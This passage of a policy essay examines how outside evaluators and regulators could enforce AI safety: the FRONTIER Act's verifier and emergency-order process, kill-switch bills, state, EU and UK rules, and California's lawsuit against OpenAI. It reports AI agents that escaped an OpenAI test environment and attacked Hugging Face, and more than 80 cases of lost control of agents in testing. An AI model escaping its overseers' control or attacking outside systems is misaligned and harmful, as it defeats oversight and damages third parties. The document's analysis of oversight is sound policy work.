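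Bank examiners also rate every bank on the same scale, and they have learned from decades of bank failures which weaknesses are dangerous. AI evaluators have no agreed scale, and for now they mostly test whether a company's evidence supports the company's claims, as METR did with the February risk report and Apollo will do at OpenAI. This is worth doing, but it lets the company decide what counts as safe. Over time its claims could become the accepted standard, much as employers' grievance procedures did in American discrimination law. Evaluators can resist this by writing down, before they see the results, what they would count as a failure.

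The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to report the terms it worked under at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period at the first level to continuous checking at the fourth that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

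OpenAI's pilots look closest to the lowest of these levels, because they are short and OpenAI decides what the evaluators may see. METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes further, but it still relies on the company's good faith. For instance, the six would struggle to detect a document that Anthropic had wrongly labelled as legally privileged. The industry has not settled on a standard, as OpenAI and Anthropic say, but that is a weak reason to offer evaluators less than they ask for when these proposals are available.

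The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep their findings confidential. METR can tell the public what it found at Anthropic within weeks. But publication is nearly the only pressure it can apply. A bank examiner who meets resistance can start a process that ends in a fine or an order, while METR's staff can only argue with Anthropic's managers, publish a critical report, or leave and say why. The agreement gives them no power to stop Anthropic if it carries on anyway.

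## Giving on-site AI oversight the force of law

Congress gave banking agencies the power to back their examiners with orders and fines, but it has given no agency similar powers over AI models. Anthropic could therefore release a model even if METR's team thought its safeguards didn't work. Several bills would change that. For now, officials rely on voluntary promises, state laws and general consumer law.

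### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The one-page document is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks that each company will have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

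A dispute between the evaluator and the managers would therefore go to the company's own directors. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the evaluator's findings, send them to the government or delay a release. The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. But its signers concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

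The federal government also tests models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the center, then under a different name, examine their models before and after release. If its staff found a danger, they could advise the company and warn other officials but couldn't order the company to fix it.

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so its position is insecure. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise CAISI and allow it $100 million a year for three years, though CAISI's guidelines would stay voluntary. A presidential order that month asked companies to let the government review their most advanced models before release. According to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order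 Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### A disagreement under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for settling such disputes is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

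The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. It could ask for unredacted records and for access to systems and employees, and would have to report any important limits on what it saw. If it found a serious weakness, the process would go like this:

1. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
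2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary its response, including the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier concludes at any point that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
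6. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The first step guards against a problem GAO found at the OCC, where a finding could disappear without a record after a call from the bank. Under the bill, the government would receive the final report without waiting for the company to forward it. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could also ask the Under Secretary to read the full report and decide whether the company had redacted too much. At present, an evaluator who objects to a redaction can usually only complain publicly.

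A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew an order. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

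### The missing step before an emergency

The bill is weakest where the verifier thinks the company's repairs are inadequate but does not expect a catastrophe soon. A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to report or misleading the government, but the bill does not list declining to carry out the verifier's recommendations as a violation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might close the gap, but the bill places this requirement among the rules for licensing verifiers and states no penalty for developers. As the bill stands, a company could probably publish the criticism, say that it disagreed, and carry on as before.

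Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, noticed the same gap. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Ayres and Braithwaite warned about agencies whose only serious power is too drastic to use, and a Commerce Secretary who could act only by declaring an imminent catastrophe would often hesitate. An emergency order could be narrow, for instance by restricting one use of a model, but it would still have to wait until the danger was imminent.

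Congress could fill the gap by letting the Under Secretary order a specific repair by a set date and fine the company for each day it is late. The next step might be to limit how many people can use the model, much as the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 aircraft a month. Either measure would cost the company money but leave it in business.

A fixed maximum fine takes the smallest share of revenue from the largest developers, which are probably the ones training the most dangerous models. A company just over the bill's revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would take more than a fifth of its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the same fine would take 0.7 percent. Several violations at once would cost more, but the same fines would still take a smaller share of the larger company's revenue.

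The bill's standard for safety would also cause disputes. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Put simply, a model passes if

B > pL

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If p is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If p is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a new model, so the company and its verifier could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes. An inspector would find a narrower rule easier to enforce. One example would be a rule that a company's monitoring must catch 95 percent of the misbehaviour that testers plant.

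### Who would choose the verifier

Under the bill, developers would hire their own verifiers, much as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors before the experiment there. But the bill has some protections that Gujarat's old system lacked. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first, much like Gujarat's back-checks. A verifier could lose its licence for approving models with inadequate safeguards, but not if it had reported the weakness and the company had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems in writing.

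These protections would work better if the Under Secretary also assigned the verifiers. If companies choose their own, they may drop a strict verifier long before a lenient one loses its licence. Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers to be strict, because licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Assignment would require enough verifiers, and the bill would have GAO report on the market every year. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a shortage could shut out new developers. That danger seems modest at first because only the very largest companies would need a verifier.

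State attorneys general could join the scheme, receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers themselves. This resembles tripartism, since a company that had won over federal officials would still have to deal with the states. But a federal lawsuit would put any state lawsuit about the same violations on hold, so a lenient federal settlement might end the matter for the states too.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to committee in July. OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's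 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its full text had not appeared by the end of November.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass, and their 56 senators are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate.

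### A shutdown power that might miss the attack behind it

A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, starts at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

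The attack might not have triggered that power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's tests and used an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it covers internal use. Embedded evaluators can see dangerous behaviour months before a model is released, and a law that applies only after release would waste that advantage.

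Other proposals would add steps at the bottom or the very top. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under a ban, an inspector would only have to decide whether a model counted as superintelligent. Even that would be hard, because Sanders and Casar's definition includes systems that only match human cognitive performance.

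### What states, the EU and Britain can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028, making it the closest of the three to the arrangements inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These laws could face federal opposition even if Congress does nothing, because a December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

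In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving them some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, a California bill from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. The register is the safer idea, because a certificate that helps developers in court could become valuable to them even if the safeguards behind it don't work, as happened with American employers' grievance procedures.

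The European Union has the fullest enforcement pyramid. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can begin with a structured dialogue, then demand documents, then evaluate the model, either directly or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. After that, it can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

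Britain has taken almost none of these steps. Government specialists at its AI Security Institute test leading models, but developers give them access by agreement, and the institute has no statutory power over a company that refuses or disagrees.

| Jurisdiction | What officials can learn | Fines | Power to halt a model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government today | What companies volunteer, or what an investigation uncovers | Only under general laws | None designed for AI models | Nearly everything between advice and a lawsuit |
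| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audits, verifiers' reports, and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days | A way to force repairs before danger is imminent |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety plans and incident reports; outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Only through the courts | State inspectors with a right to enter or test |
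| European Union | Documents and evaluations that companies must provide | Up to 3 percent of turnover | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in Europe | Uncertain reach over models used only inside a company |
| United Kingdom | What developers agree to share | None | None | Any power over a developer that disagrees |

### From a request for documents to a lawsuit

Agencies usually begin by asking companies for information. Even at this stage, the EU can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into AI developers and can compel companies to produce documents. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

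That gives voluntary promises some legal weight. If a company told the public that evaluators had employee-level access and then secretly kept them from important records, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive. But companies can protect themselves by promising less, and the White House accord is so general that a violation would be hard to prove.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further, subpoenaing OpenAI in October 2026 and suing it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. The Associated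 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change how it works. An order to change its testing could do more than the fines, but a court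 may take years to issue one, and a judge knows less about the systems than an evaluator who has worked with them.

The suit may also make AI companies less candid with evaluators for fear of being sued, since much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures. The Environmental Protection Agency created its Audit Policy to address the same problem. Excusing OpenAI because it was open about the attack would be unfair to Hugging Face. It would be better to make reporting compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would, and to penalise concealment more heavily than a promptly reported incident.

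Public Citizen and other non-profits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to halt further development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026), a Russian trade report. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected such a sweeping demand from groups that can't see which companies are careful.

### When a company rewrites its own rules

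Evaluators often check whether a company keeps its own commitments, but the company can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It removed that commitment in February 2026, mainly because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Critics replied that the promise was valuable because it bound Anthropic even when competitors pressed ahead.

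Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. A developer that pauses, like a utility that pays for a safety measure, bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all developers. It also shows that a company's promise is a poor substitute for such a rule, because the competitive pressure to break it was always likely to be strongest when a pause was most needed.

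An evaluator who only compared Anthropic's conduct with its current policy would have found no violation after the change. The FRONTIER Act would make such rewriting more visible but would not forbid it. A developer that materially changed its safety plan would have 30 days to publish a justification, and the annual compliance audit would then measure the company against the new plan. Two other parts of the bill could limit how far a company weakens its plan. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety plans, and the verifier would judge whether a plan was good enough as well as whether the company followed it.

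### Government inspectors inside an AI company

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors and verifiers would do the work inside developers, and federal officials would read their reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. A 2025 Senate bill would have required the Energy Department to test them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An agency could review or test the models from its own offices, without a permanent post at the company like the one an NRC resident inspector has at a nuclear plant.

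One advantage of a permanent post is that the company could not end the inspector's access after an unwelcome report or refuse to renew a contract. The inspector would also work for the agency that can fine the company or issue an order, so a warning would not have to pass from a private organisation to officials who have never seen the system. The posts would be easy to fund. Ten inspectors at $500,000 each a year, including support, would cost $5 million. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a fee to cover the inspectors would add about 0.15 percent to that spending.

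Finding the ten people would be harder. AI companies can pay far more than most agencies, and the work is becoming more difficult. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, says it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Access achieves little when an inspector cannot interpret what he sees, as happened at Davis-Besse. The example of Britain's institute suggests that a government can recruit capable testers if it tries, but an American agency would need many more of them to keep a team at every large developer.

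Secrecy is another drawback. Government inspectors might have to keep their findings confidential, as bank examiners do. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the verifiers' reports to the government from freedom of information requests, although companies would have to publish redacted versions. Replacing METR's team at Anthropic with government inspectors could therefore leave the public less informed, even if the government learned more. Congress could avoid that by adding inspectors without removing METR's right to publish.

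The most serious objection is political control. The bill gives the power to stop a model to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. The Secretary serves a president who has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, is also a reason for caution. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

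Political pressure could also work against a company. An official could threaten to halt a model because its maker had criticised the president. The FRONTIER Act guards against that by giving the company a hearing and a right to go to court. It does much less to guard against a Secretary who ignores a justified warning. Congress would receive every emergency order, but it would receive nothing when the Secretary declined to issue one. The bill could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days, give reasons for any refusal, and send the answer to Congress.
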